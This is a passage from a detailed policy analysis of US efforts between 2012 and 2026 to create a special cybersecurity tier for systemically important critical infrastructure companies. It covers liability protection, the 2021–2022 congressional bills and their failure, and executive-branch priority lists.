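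- had reported the incident to CISA's director.

The reporting condition would not apply if the company first learned of the incident from a federal agency. The limit would not cover harm from criminal or gross negligence. Gross negligence is roughly extreme carelessness, so a company could make an ordinary mistake and keep its protection.

The limit changed a good deal between the 2012 bill and the later draft.

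| Text | Which incidents | What it would block | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act of 2012 | Those related to a cyber risk the government had identified | Punitive damages only | Adopt required measures; pass assessments, certify or hold an exemption; be in "substantial compliance" |
| Solarium report, March 2020 | Attacks by nation-states, terrorist organizations or designated transnational criminal groups | Liability in general | Comply in good faith with all requirements |
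| Staff draft, July 2020 | Those related to a cyber risk the government had identified | All damages the incident directly caused | Adopt required measures; certify or hold an exemption; be in "substantial compliance" |
| Later draft | Any cyber incident | All damages or harm the incident directly or indirectly caused | Adopt required measures; certify or hold an exemption; be in compliance; report the incident |

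The protection grew wider and, in the later draft, harder to qualify for. Dropping the word "substantial" could matter a great deal, because a company with tens of thousands of computers will rarely have all of them in order, and a plaintiff's lawyer would need to find only one relevant lapse. The company would also have to show a court that it met the conditions, so it could still face an expensive dispute over its security records.

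The exemption clause seems to contain a mistake inherited from the 2012 bill. An exempt company would not have to adopt the measures or file a certificate, but to qualify for the liability limit it would still have to show that its measures satisfied the standards. A careful company might therefore refuse an exemption.

The strongest objection to the liability limit is that it moves losses onto people who had no say in the company's security. The draft has no compensation fund, and customers can seldom recover their losses from ransomware gangs. Jhangiani and Kennis answered that a company that meets a clear legal standard deserves protection when it is attacked anyway. That is a fair answer if the standards are demanding enough to prevent many attacks, but if they are weak, customers give up their right to sue and get little in return.

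### A breached pipeline operator

Suppose the Secretary has designated a company that runs a large fuel pipeline. The standards require multifactor authentication on all remote connections, and in January the company certifies that it complies. In May, intelligence analysts find evidence that a ransomware gang is planning to attack the pipeline. The Director of National Intelligence must pass this on within five days, or within 24 hours of determining that the attack is imminent.

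The company receives the warning and tightens its defenses, but the gang tricks an employee into approving a login and locks the billing system. The company reports the attack to CISA that afternoon and shuts the pipeline for six days. Homeland Security calls, offers help and alerts other designated companies that may be at risk. Filling stations that ran dry and airlines that canceled flights then sue for their losses.

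The liability limit applies. The company had the required measures in place, had certified them, was complying when the gang struck, and reported the attack. The employee's mistake was at most ordinary negligence. The filling stations and airlines must bear their own losses or claim on their insurance. Small changes in the facts would change the result.

| Change in the facts | Does the limit hold? | Reason |
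|---|---|---|
| In April, a contractor opened a remote account without multifactor authentication, and the gang used it | No | The company was not complying at the time of the attack, whatever it had certified in January |
| The company's defenses were sound, but it never filed its certificate | No | It had neither a certificate nor an exemption |
| The company paid the ransom quietly and told no one | No | It did not report the attack |
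| The FBI discovered the intrusion and told the company | Yes, even without a report | The company first heard of the attack from a federal agency |
| The company reported the attack three months later | Unclear | The draft sets no deadline for the report |
| Managers received a warning about a specific weakness and ignored it for weeks | Probably not | A court could find gross negligence |

An ignored warning could set the two halves of the bargain against each other. Intelligence helps a company defend itself, but it also creates a record of what managers knew and when. A company that received a precise warning and did nothing would be worse off in court than one the government never warned.

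If the company lost the limit, the filling stations would still have to prove their case under ordinary law, as they would today. The limit covers only the designated company, so the filling stations could sue the maker of a defective remote access tool even if the limit applied. If the company had broken the rules, its regulator could fine it whether or not anyone else sued.

Under the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's original recommendation, a company's liability protection would also have depended on who attacked it. If the attackers were a new gang that the government had not yet listed as a transnational criminal group, even a company with perfect security would have had no protection. The company might also have waited months for investigators to identify the attackers. The later draft avoids this problem by covering any cyber incident, but it does not define the term, so it is unclear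 whether a faulty software update with no attacker, like CrowdStrike's in July 2024, would count.

### Why the drafters tied duties to support

The commission described the arrangement as a "social contract of shared responsibility." The government handles most areas of national defense itself, but in cyberspace private companies own most of the targets and must do much of the defensive work, with the government in a supporting role. The public therefore depends on security decisions it cannot see, made by companies that cannot match the foreign intelligence services they face. The commission wanted the government to be assured that the companies took security seriously, and the companies to be assured that the government would use its full powers to help them.

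Some of those powers, such as arresting attackers or retaliating against them, have no private substitute. Tom Fanning, who ran the electric utility Southern Company and served on the commission, said in March 2020 that companies had long worked with Homeland Security to prepare for and respond to attacks. In remarks that Eversden reported, he said the missing piece was "aligning with the folks that can hold the bad guys accountable," such as the FBI and the military's Cyber Command.

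Connecting particular duties with particular kinds of support also makes practical sense. Federal responders can help a victim sooner if it reports an attack quickly. A company needs staff and systems to act on a detailed warning, and the security standards would make designated companies more likely to have both. A court needs some standard to decide whether a company has earned protection from lawsuits.

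Fairness to competitors was another concern. If the government gives secret intelligence to one bank, rival banks may complain of favoritism. The commission wanted Congress to state that sharing intelligence with designated companies was not unlawful favoritism, and the later draft does so. In their World Economic Forum (2022) article, Joshi and Beato asked whether subsidizing backup equipment for all critical infrastructure, which in the United States could mean many thousands of companies, would be "a major anti-competitive act." They saw a much smaller category as the solution. Duties also help, since rivals have less to complain about if the favored company takes on obligations in return for its advantages.

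### Whether either half could work alone

The pairing had critics before the commission existed. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, written about the 2012 act, argued that better information sharing "should not be contingent on regulation." The conservative think tank wanted Congress to remove obstacles to sharing first and consider regulation later, if at all. This is a reasonable point about intelligence, because warning a power company that hackers are inside its network benefits the public whether or not the company has filed a certificate.

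The government was already helping companies without the bargain. By 2020, power companies were working with the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense through a joint program, according to Eversden. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, part of the Director of National Intelligence's office, later gave infrastructure owners monthly classified briefings. But agencies can easily withdraw support that they provide at their own discretion. Ma and Montgomery reported that in August 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard announced the center's closure, which ended the briefings. A law like the later draft would still have required the Director to warn designated companies, though it would not have saved the center.

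Voluntary support also leaves the government unsure whether companies are using it. In 2023 the commission's successor project reviewed the Colonial Pipeline attack and concluded that voluntary standards and relationships built before the crisis had "proved insufficient," according to Industrial Cyber's *CSC 2.0 report suggests revising public-private collaboration to protect US critical infrastructure*. Colonial might never have called CISA unprompted, which weakens the case for relying on companies' goodwill, though one attack cannot prove that voluntary programs fail in general.

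Duties could also work without new support. Banks and electric utilities already follow binding security rules without special protection from lawsuits, and a regulator can check for multifactor authentication without sharing intelligence. Duties alone would probably improve everyday security, but they would do less against a foreign intelligence service, whose methods a company may learn about only from the government. They would also give companies little reason to be candid, since an honest account of a breach can become evidence in a lawsuit.

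Governments could also introduce the two halves of the bargain in sequence. An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) recommends that they first offer priority companies support and regular collaboration, then consider mandatory requirements if security does not improve. Some of the commission's leaders were willing to start that way. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyberspace Solarium leaders back Katko bill approach to securing most-critical infrastructure* reported that Senator King and Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director, praised Representative Katko's 2021 bill even though it had no mandatory security requirements. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, also urged Congress to pass the bill, but regretted that the bill left out certification and liability protection, which the institute considered vital. Waiting makes requirements politically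 harder to introduce, however, because companies that already receive support have less reason to accept duties later.

Unlike intelligence warnings and emergency help, the liability limit clearly depends on the duties. If Congress shielded companies from lawsuits without setting standards, it would remove one of their reasons to invest in security and leave their customers with the losses. The limit may also be the best thing the government can offer a company that would otherwise resist the duties.

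The executive branch can supply much of the rest alone. CISA (2023) asked its outside advisers what benefits and obligations should apply to systemically important companies and how to put them into practice "in the absence of legislation." President Biden's 2024 memorandum then directed CISA to identify the companies but did not specify the benefits or obligations. That September, *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) made filling this gap the first of its ten recommendations to the next administration and Congress. But the White House cannot complete the bargain without Congress. As Montgomery explained on a podcast (Pivot Point Security, 2022), liability protection has "got to stand up in court," and an executive order is not enough for that.

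## Why Congress did not enact the tier

Between July 2021 and December 2022, members of Congress tried three times to write some version of the tier into law. Senator Angus King's bill addressed systemically important infrastructure, but the version a committee approved had no process for designating companies. Representative John Katko's bill offered companies support without new duties, and leading Democrats would not accept it on those terms. Representative Jim Langevin then added a different version to the annual defense policy bill. The House passed it in July 2022, but after banks and other industries campaigned against it, House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final law.

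### King's Senate bill

King, who had co-chaired the Solarium Commission, introduced the *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* in the Senate on July 27, 2021, as lead sponsor, with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Ben Sasse. One of its stated purposes was "to address Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure."

That November, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee adopted a substitute text from two Democrats, Jacky Rosen and Maggie Hassan, that struck several sections. The approved version would have given CISA's director a five-year term and started a pilot program for sharing threat information, but it had no procedure for designating companies. *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* (2022), the committee's report on the bill, gives no reason for the cuts. The committee concluded that the remaining text would have no regulatory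 impact, but three Republicans still voted against it. The committee did not file its report until December 2022, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

### Katko's bill

Katko introduced H.R. 5491 in the House on October 5, 2021, with Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. In the House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *Katko, Spanberger Lead Major Effort To Secure Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure* (2021), the sponsors promised the infrastructure's owners benefits "without any additional burden." Katko said they had worked extensively with industry on the selection process and wanted to find the economy's single points of failure.

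Industry would have had a large part in that process. CISA's director would have set the criteria after consulting the sectors' lead agencies, trade associations and representatives of the industries most likely to be affected. The director would then have notified the owner of each element of infrastructure that met the criteria and given the owner 30 days to submit further information before the designation became final. CISA would have had a year to produce the list. The list would have had no size limit, and only officials who needed it for their work could have seen it.

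Owners who agreed to coordinate closely with CISA would have had priority for its resources. CISA would also have favored designated owners when it chose companies for joint cyber defense planning, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have prioritized their applications for security clearances. Owners could have refused to take part without penalty.

The government's commitments were weak too. The bill required CISA to "seek" closer coordination, "encourage" owners to accept network monitoring, and favor them in planning "to the extent practicable." It set no deadlines for intelligence warnings and, as the R Street Institute noted in a comparison with the Solarium proposal, only required CISA to report on opportunities for better intelligence support.

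The bill went to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security the day after its introduction, and that referral is the last House action listed for it. Democrats controlled the House at the time, and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Katko was the full committee's senior Republican, but he could not move the bill without Democratic support.

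### The April 2022 hearing

Clarke had helped write several voluntary cybersecurity programs into law, but at a hearing on April 6, 2022, she said Congress should be candid about their limits. In her opening statement, *Mobilizing Our Cyber Defenses*, Clarke (2022) pointed out that federal officials had spent months warning companies that Russia might retaliate against them with cyberattacks, but the government had no way of knowing whether the companies had acted on the warnings.

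Clarke also argued that making a list was not enough. In her view, the national asset database and the Section 9 list had both disappointed because Congress or the administration had put off deciding what listed companies would have to do and what they would receive. "That will not happen on my watch," she said. Langevin made a similar complaint about CISA, which had started identifying systemically important entities without waiting for a law. He thought its selection process was rigorous but could not tell what the agency would do with the results.

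Republicans defended the voluntary approach. Garbarino invited a CISA official to explain its importance, and Katko warned against losing sight of the value of voluntary relationships. The usual argument for such relationships is that companies speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish them. Nextgov's *Partisan Rift Stalls Efforts to Secure Critical Infrastructure from Cyberattack* (2022) reports that Katko acknowledged "conflicting opinions between my colleagues and myself" about the right direction.

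Clarke had good reason to fear that a list without duties would never gain them, since the Section 9 list had already gone nine years without any. But King and Mark Montgomery, the Solarium Commission's former executive director, had been willing to start with Katko's bill and add duties later. House supporters of the bargain held out for the list and the duties together, and as a result got neither into law. They may not have lost much, because CISA was already making a list and could give the companies on it priority without new legislation.

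### The question of cloud providers

Langevin, Katko and Clarke kept negotiating after the hearing. A House Democratic aide told Nextgov that they hoped to introduce a bipartisan bill that summer with both benefits and obligations (*Lawmakers Weighing Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers*, 2022).

The negotiators also had to decide whether to include the largest cloud companies in the tier. These companies rent computing power and storage to other businesses, and they had benefited from the Section 9 list's exemption for commercial information technology. The aide said lawmakers were considering adding them because so many other services relied on them.

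Including cloud companies would have helped the tier cover the most important dependencies, but it would also have antagonized an industry that had little experience of security regulation and had resisted it before. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had helped keep related Solarium recommendations for defense contractors out of the fiscal 2021 defense law. Langevin's eventual text neither named cloud providers nor exempted them, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could have designated them under the same criteria as other companies.

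### Langevin's amendment

The joint bill had not appeared by July 2022, when Langevin filed an amendment, dated July 9, to the U.S. House of Representatives' defense policy bill for fiscal 2023. Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so members often attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. The House adopted the amendment on July 14 (Friedman, 2022, *House passes major defense policy bill*). It did so by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted (Defense Daily, *House Passes Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Measure In Defense Bill*).

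Langevin's amendment would have given the Secretary a year to set criteria and procedures, and then the power to designate up to 200 entities. Its rules for raising that cap and for appealing a designation were close to those in the commission's later draft.

The main duty was to report on supply chains. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would have set reporting requirements, which could have obliged a company to:

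- identify the systems, suppliers, software and services it depended on, if they could affect national critical functions;
- name the outside companies that provided them;
- describe how it managed the risks from those suppliers; and
- pass on any documented security measures that the suppliers had taken.

A designated payments company, for example, might have had to tell CISA which cloud provider hosted its main system, what security it required of that provider and what backup arrangements the provider had documented.

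The amendment would have created a council of federal agencies under CISA's director and the National Cyber Director. The council's security goals would have been guidance, and the amendment itself would not have required any particular security measures. The council would also have studied possible minimum benchmarks for designated companies, looked for gaps in regulation and drafted legislation to fill them.

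The amendment also gave CISA no fine or other sanction to use against companies that ignored the reporting requirements, even though ignoring them would have been illegal. Full compliance would not have reduced a company's exposure to lawsuits after an attack.

The government's duties were more demanding. The amendment kept the commission's deadlines for intelligence warnings and would have required the Secretary to help designated companies respond to and recover from serious attacks. Langevin said the partnership would give companies more support "without overburdensome regulation" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Proposed New Data Security Rules Could Prove Duplicative*, 2022).

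The table compares the two House texts with the later commission draft, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 5.1* (2022).

| | Commission's later draft | Katko's bill, 2021 | Langevin's amendment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 120 companies; could rise by half every four years | None | 200 entities; could rise by half every four years |
| Companies' duties | Meet binding security standards, keep response plans, certify compliance every year and report on supply chains if asked | None | Report on supply chains |
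| Government support | Threat warnings within five days, or 24 hours if imminent; priority help after an attack; joint planning | Priority for CISA's resources, joint planning and security clearances | Threat warnings within five days, or 24 hours if imminent; priority help after an attack; joint planning |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes, for companies that meet the conditions | None | None |
| Enforcement | Government assessments and civil penalties | None | No penalties |
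| Names of companies | Not classified | Only for officials who need them | Kept in a register; no rule on publication |

Langevin had criticized Katko's bill for lacking obligations, but his own amendment was much closer to that bill than to the commission's draft. In Nextgov's *Finance Sector Deals Latest Blow to Cyber Solarium Construct Teetering in NDAA* (2022), Montgomery, who was still campaigning for the commission's proposals, called the amendment "only a partial attempt" at the original objective.

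### Industry's objections and the replies

Trade associations argued against the amendment in two letters. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees on July 29. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and 17 other trade associations wrote to the same senators on September 16. Their members included oil and gas companies, insurers, telecommunications carriers, technology firms and water utilities.

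Banks objected that the tier would duplicate the cybersecurity supervision they already received from financial regulators. Their associations argued that "yet another layer of reporting" to different agencies would distract banks from defending their networks, according to GARP. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies added that the government had been identifying the most important companies since 2013 and that a federal council was already trying to reduce duplicate incident reports.

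Montgomery replied that existing regulations would count as the standard for banks. This somewhat overstated what the amendment did, since it set no security standards that a bank's existing rules could satisfy. But the Secretary did have to accept any report a company already filed if it substantially met the requirements, and could not ask for a different version. Montgomery also thought the banks were hurting themselves by opposing the amendment, because they relied on cloud services, satellites, pipelines and water systems that had much weaker rules.

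The Chamber's coalition doubted that this clause would help much, because companies would still have to prepare detailed material that no other agency requested. That may be true, but such material would not be a duplicate. When Nextgov asked a banking industry source about this contradiction, the source said the opposition was ultimately about how CISA would use the data and whether adversaries could obtain it.

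The banks' better argument was that the reports would give attackers "a roadmap for how to attack a firm," as their associations warned in a letter quoted at length in Nextgov's *Banking Groups Urge Senators to Reject NDAA Provision as Harmful to Cybersecurity* (2022). They were concerned about the contents of the reports, not the list of names. Montgomery dismissed the argument by asking whether the banks would also advise people not to pay taxes in case someone hacked the Internal Revenue Service.

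The comparison is weak because a stolen tax return harms one taxpayer, while a stolen file on 200 companies' dependencies could show an attacker which supplier to hit to disrupt many of them at once. Government systems were also not especially safe. The SolarWinds hackers had broken into several federal departments, including Homeland Security, less than two years before the letter.

The amendment also did little to reassure the banks. It directed the Secretary to ensure the security of "any information obtained by a systemically important entity." The drafters presumably meant information obtained *from* such an entity. As written, the clause protected what companies received and did not mention what CISA collected. Congress could have fixed the wording and limited how much detail CISA kept. But some of the risk was unavoidable, because CISA had to combine companies' information to find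 the suppliers that many of them shared.

The coalition also objected to regulation itself. It said voluntary partnerships had been "largely successful" and that the many attacks companies had prevented received too little attention. It argued that the amendment would turn CISA from a partner into an agency that imposed requirements. BSA, a software industry association, had a narrower objection. Its policy director, Henry Young, told Nextgov that another category of companies would add complexity, and that simpler requirements would let organizations spend less time on compliance.

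Nobody outside the companies can easily check how many attacks they have prevented. Clarke similarly argued that the government could not tell whether they were heeding its warnings. Tina Won Sherman of GAO testified at the April hearing that the voluntary system made it harder to put security standards in place. The coalition also exaggerated how much power CISA would gain, since the amendment would have let it demand reports but not security measures. But companies had reason to see the amendment as a first step, because it would have set up a council to draft further legislation and study minimum standards for the companies on the list.

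The coalition's last main argument was that the promised benefits "do not appear in the legislation." This was wrong, because the text included deadlines for warnings and priority help after an attack. Elsewhere in the letter, the coalition acknowledged the intelligence provisions but judged them inadequate. Companies with strong security teams wanted to work continuously with agencies that can legally disrupt foreign hackers, which CISA does not do. The coalition asked Congress to fund a voluntary program for this in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The banks also wanted closer work with intelligence agencies, backed by clear legal authority and money.

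The coalition's complaint was stronger on lawsuits, because the commission had offered companies protection from them and Langevin's amendment did not. The coalition wanted legal protection to accompany existing and future cybersecurity requirements, and it wanted federal law to override state rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Montgomery agreed that including all the benefits and burdens would have been better, but he had little sympathy for the companies. He said industry lobbyists had been "consistently unhelpful" about the more complete versions as well.

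Both groups also objected to the process. The banks said legislation this important deserved committee hearings and debate. The coalition said the House had not properly vetted the amendment, called it "not fixable as crafted" and asked the next Congress to start again. The April hearing had covered the general idea three months before Langevin filed his text. A hearing on the text might have exposed the mistake in the clause on protecting information.

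### The rewrite and the final law

The Senate Armed Services Committee had left the tier out of its version of the defense bill, so supporters needed to add it on the Senate floor or persuade House and Senate negotiators to keep the House provision. In late September, Representative Mike Gallagher, the commission's other co-chair, said he and his allies had revised the provision in "a good faith attempt to meet them halfway." King said they wanted to ease industry's concerns "without gutting the bill."

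Gallagher said the new version had a process for dealing with the duplicate reporting that worried the banks, but he did not say whether it addressed the Chamber's broader opposition to regulation, according to Washington Technology's *Industry objections spur changes to cybersecurity provisions in defense bill*. The article also says the council of agencies would choose the companies. Langevin's July text gave that power to the Secretary, so either the rewrite moved it or the article was mistaken. *Solarium leaders* (Friedman, 2022) reported that the sponsors expected a Senate vote in October.

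The final bill that negotiators released in December did not include the tier. The House passed the bill 350 to 80 on December 8, the Senate passed it 83 to 11 on December 15, and President Biden signed it on December 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*.

### What explains the failure

Katko's bill failed for fairly clear reasons. Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee that had the bill, said publicly that a list without benefits and burdens was not enough, and Katko confirmed that they disagreed. Negotiations continued after the April dispute, but the bill made no further progress.

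The reason the final defense law left out Langevin's amendment is less clear. Nextgov's *Key Cyber and Tech Provisions Included—and Excluded—from the Final NDAA* (2022) reported that negotiators had excluded the tier "after opposition from industry," as analysts had predicted. The official explanation in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement* (2022) gives no reason for most of the House provisions that negotiators rejected. It notes only that the Senate had nothing similar and that the final agreement does not include the provision.

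There is good circumstantial evidence that industry's opposition mattered. The sponsors rewrote the proposal because of that opposition, and the negotiators also dropped a House provision on software supply chains that technology companies had opposed.

But the tier already had little support in the Senate before either letter arrived. The homeland security committee had approved King's bill without a tier in November 2021, and the Armed Services Committee had filed its defense bill without one about two weeks before the banks wrote. The letters could not have caused those decisions, though companies may have lobbied privately earlier.

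Less controversial proposals also failed. The final law left out a five-year term for CISA's director, although observers had expected little opposition and the Senate homeland security committee had approved the term the year before. It also left out a training program for veterans, even though senators from both parties had proposed a matching version. Defense bill negotiators drop many provisions for reasons that outsiders never learn. Industry's opposition probably made the tier much easier to drop, but the available evidence does not show that this opposition was the only reason or that the tier would have survived without it.

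It is also uncertain whether the full bargain, with both duties and legal protection, would have done better. Katko's bill had no duties, so it did not satisfy Democrats who wanted companies to take on more responsibility. Langevin's amendment had a duty but no protection from lawsuits, the benefit companies most wanted from Congress. A bill with both might have attracted more support from each side, but it might also have attracted more opposition, since binding standards and penalties would have alarmed the Chamber's coalition far more than supply chain reports did. The coalition had asked for legal protection without offering to accept new duties in exchange.

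CISA's own work may have reduced the pressure for a law. Its officials had made clear before the April hearing that they would identify the most important companies whether or not Congress told them to. A senator who disliked the amendment could therefore reject it and still expect CISA to produce a list. CISA could not create penalties or legal protection by itself, but Langevin's amendment did not include them either.

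### After 2022

The effort lost its main sponsors in the House when Langevin and Katko left Congress in January 2023. Republicans, who had defended the voluntary approach at the hearing, also took control of the House that month. The commission's successor project kept asking for benefits and obligations for systemically important companies.

Members of Congress have continued to propose more modest infrastructure security bills. A Senate bill from May 2026, for example, would set up a task force of federal agencies and require a report on the targeting of American critical infrastructure. The summary in PolicySoup's *S. 4565 (119th) Legislative Design* mentions no special group of companies and lists the bill as still in committee.

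## Priority lists made without a law

Presidents have been able to identify the most important companies without Congress. President Obama ordered a list in 2013, President Biden ordered a successor in 2024, and in November 2026 CISA announced that it had picked about 100 companies for talks about their security. Officials use such lists to decide whom to warn and help first. The lists do not allow officials to fine companies that ignore their advice or grant protection from lawsuits to companies that follow it, and a new administration can easily abandon them.

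### The Section 9 list

In November 2012 the Senate blocked the Cybersecurity Act, and three months later President Obama issued an order under his existing authority. Section 9 of *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

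"Catastrophic" is a stricter standard than "debilitating," the word in the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. But regional effects were enough, so a water system serving one large metropolitan area could qualify. A cyber incident also had to be able to cause the harm, so a dam that an earthquake might destroy would not qualify unless hackers could do comparable damage.

The Secretary had to apply consistent criteria, consult industry and the sectors' lead agencies, and update the list every year. Owners would learn confidentially that they were on it and why. They could then submit information and ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order gave them no right to go to court.

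Obama also barred the Secretary from listing "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services." Read literally, this would still allow the Secretary to list a service that only businesses use, such as a cloud platform that hosts a bank's systems. But the House negotiators of 2022 believed the largest cloud companies had benefited from the exclusion.

It has become harder to defend as other industries have moved their computing to those companies. Montgomery (2026), the Solarium Commission's former executive director, told a House subcommittee that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63 percent of the cloud market. In October 2025, a configuration error in one Amazon region disrupted payment apps, banks, AT&T and Delta Air Lines. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars.

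The one definite advantage of being listed was priority for security clearances, which the Secretary had to speed up for staff at infrastructure companies. A clearance allows an executive to read a classified warning, but it does not oblige any agency to send one. The order did set up a process for warning companies targeted by hackers, but it covered unlisted companies too.

Being on the list required nothing of a company that had no security regulator. The order told the Commerce Department to develop a framework of good security practices, which companies could choose to adopt. Lead agencies would report to the president each year on how far the listed companies were taking part. Regulators had to consider the list when they reviewed whether their existing rules were strong enough, but the order gave them no new powers.

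Four years later, in 2017, the government was still working out what support to offer Section 9 companies. In Executive Order 13800, President Trump told agencies to identify the powers and capabilities they could use to support these companies. According to *President Issues Executive Order to Strengthen Cybersecurity of Federal Networks*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a report with recommendations was due within 180 days.

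### The list under NSM-22

CISA began work on a new list before Congress or the president had instructed it to. While Congress was still debating legislation, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency was mapping "primary systemically important entities," or "Pisces," according to PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It*. Biden made the project official in April 2024 with NSM-22, which required CISA to identify systemically important entities but set no deadline.

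The day before Biden signed the memorandum, senior officials described the list to reporters on condition of anonymity. One of them said it had "less than 500 entities," that CISA was finishing checking it with industry, and that the government would not publish it, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Nextgov/FCW's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo on key sectors* (2024) put the number at around 500 and seemed to apply it to the old Section 9 list, but in the transcript the official appears to be describing the new one.

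Even a list somewhat below 500 would be about four times as long as the Solarium Commission's proposed cap of 120 companies. It would average about 30 companies per sector, which may be too many for an agency to know well. A president can shorten a list at any time, but nothing in the memorandum forced officials to leave out lower-priority companies.

The new list replaced the old one in practice, and CISA says it also satisfies the requirement in Obama's 2013 order. The definition in NSM-22 does not exclude commercial information technology, and it covers malfunctions as well as attacks. But it requires harm on a national scale, so a purely regional catastrophe no longer qualifies.

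Under NSM-22, listed companies were to get higher priority for federal support, including "other operational resources" and information about reducing risks. The Director of National Intelligence had a year to issue guidance on promptly notifying agencies of specific, credible threats to infrastructure. The Solarium Commission's draft law was much stricter, with fixed deadlines for warning the companies themselves.

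Biden's officials also wanted the list to lead to requirements for the companies on it. On the press call, one said they would consider minimum cybersecurity standards for those companies. The memorandum directed agencies with regulatory powers to use them, and gave the sectors' lead agencies 270 days to review those powers and propose any others they needed. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) called this a shift away from the voluntary approach that had prevailed since the Clinton administration. But the memorandum did not give agencies the power to regulate industries they couldn't already regulate.

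NSM-22 also set no standard measures for ranking infrastructure. CISA was to build the list mainly from what each sector's lead agency considered important, and the memorandum did not mention national critical functions, CISA's own tool for tracing dependencies across sectors. A software supplier that ranked 40th in importance to each of ten sectors might appear on none of the agencies' lists, although its failure would disrupt all ten sectors at once. CISA could add such a company from other information, but only if it thought to look for one.

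The same analysis warned in July 2024 that the next administration could rescind or change NSM-22 without Congress. The Trump administration has done neither, but GAO reported in September 2026 that NSM-22 was under review and, as of August, was no longer on the White House's public website. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026) noted that the White House had given no date for a replacement.

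A memorandum under review still formally binds agencies until a president withdraws it, but few officials will start ambitious work under one that may soon disappear. The push for minimum standards looks especially weak, since the White House promised in March 2026 to remove burdensome or ineffective cybersecurity regulations. If Trump rescinded NSM-22 but kept the 2013 order, the Secretary would still have to produce an annual list under that order, and its exclusion for commercial information technology would apply again.

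### Whether the lists have worked

Secrecy makes both lists hard to judge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that caused the worst disruptions were on them, and no one seems to have published a comparison of security at companies on the lists and at similar companies left off. The annual reports under the 2013 order went to the president. They would have shown how many listed companies joined a voluntary program, but joining does not prove that a company became safer.

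Auditors have looked more closely at a separate list, the classified inventory of assets that Congress required in 2007. From 2009, the Department of Homeland Security assessed each asset against thresholds for four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. In 2022, CISA and others told GAO that the results were of little use.

This test was more precise than the one in NSM-22, but in 2013 GAO found that the department had frequently changed its criteria and the format for nominations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several states also said they lacked the expertise to estimate the consequences of a complex system's failure, which would make a numerical threshold of little help to them.

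The Congressional Research Service describes GAO's findings on this program as mixed, and they apply only partly to the company lists, because federal agencies that know an industry should be better at picking companies than a state office filling in a form. But the Trump administration has moved responsibility toward the states. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told federal bodies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states, and days later Trump signed an order giving state and local governments a larger role in preparedness. A year later, the policies needed to carry out that order had still not appeared. If states end up supplying the information for future lists, the problems GAO found may return.

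Montgomery told the subcommittee that GAO found in 2021 that CISA had not assessed whether its support for communications companies was effective. GAO's recommendation that CISA do so was still open in April 2026. Most of the sectors' lead agencies also had no way to determine how well companies were following recommended standards. Without one, officials cannot show that companies at the top of a list are better protected than the rest.

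Montgomery is not neutral, because he helps write the annual reports of the commission's successor project, which wants Congress to enact the tier. In 2024 the project complained that the government had not defined the benefits and obligations of the companies it selected. That complaint is easy to verify from NSM-22 and would hold even if CISA had picked every company correctly.

### The end of the partnership council

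Officials also need a way to talk candidly with companies on a list. In March 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the main forum for private meetings. According to Montgomery, industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cybersecurity working group.

Around the same time, the administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts that investigated major attacks. The board was still examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications networks. The owners of those networks are obvious candidates for a list of systemically important companies, and they could have learned from the board's findings what had gone wrong.

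In July 2026 CISA established ANCHOR-CI to replace the council (ANCHOR stands for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience). Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that it was meant to expand information sharing and strengthen coordination between government and industry. Infrastructure companies had been asking for it, and it could restore some of the meetings that stopped in 2025.

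ANCHOR-CI does not give companies the legal protection that the Solarium Commission proposed. A department can set up a forum for private discussions, but it cannot give participants immunity from customer lawsuits over a breach, or stop a later secretary from closing the forum, as Noem closed the last one. In March 2026, before the replacement existed, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might put a partnership framework into law, with provisions for holding confidential discussions and sharing sensitive information. That would make a forum harder to abolish, but it would not by itself limit lawsuits.

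### A smaller CISA

Priority access to CISA's help is less useful when the agency has fewer people to provide it. In November 2025, after deep staff cuts, then-acting director Madhu Gottumukkala told employees in a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive that CISA was "hampered by an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas." He said the losses had limited the agency's ability to support national security.

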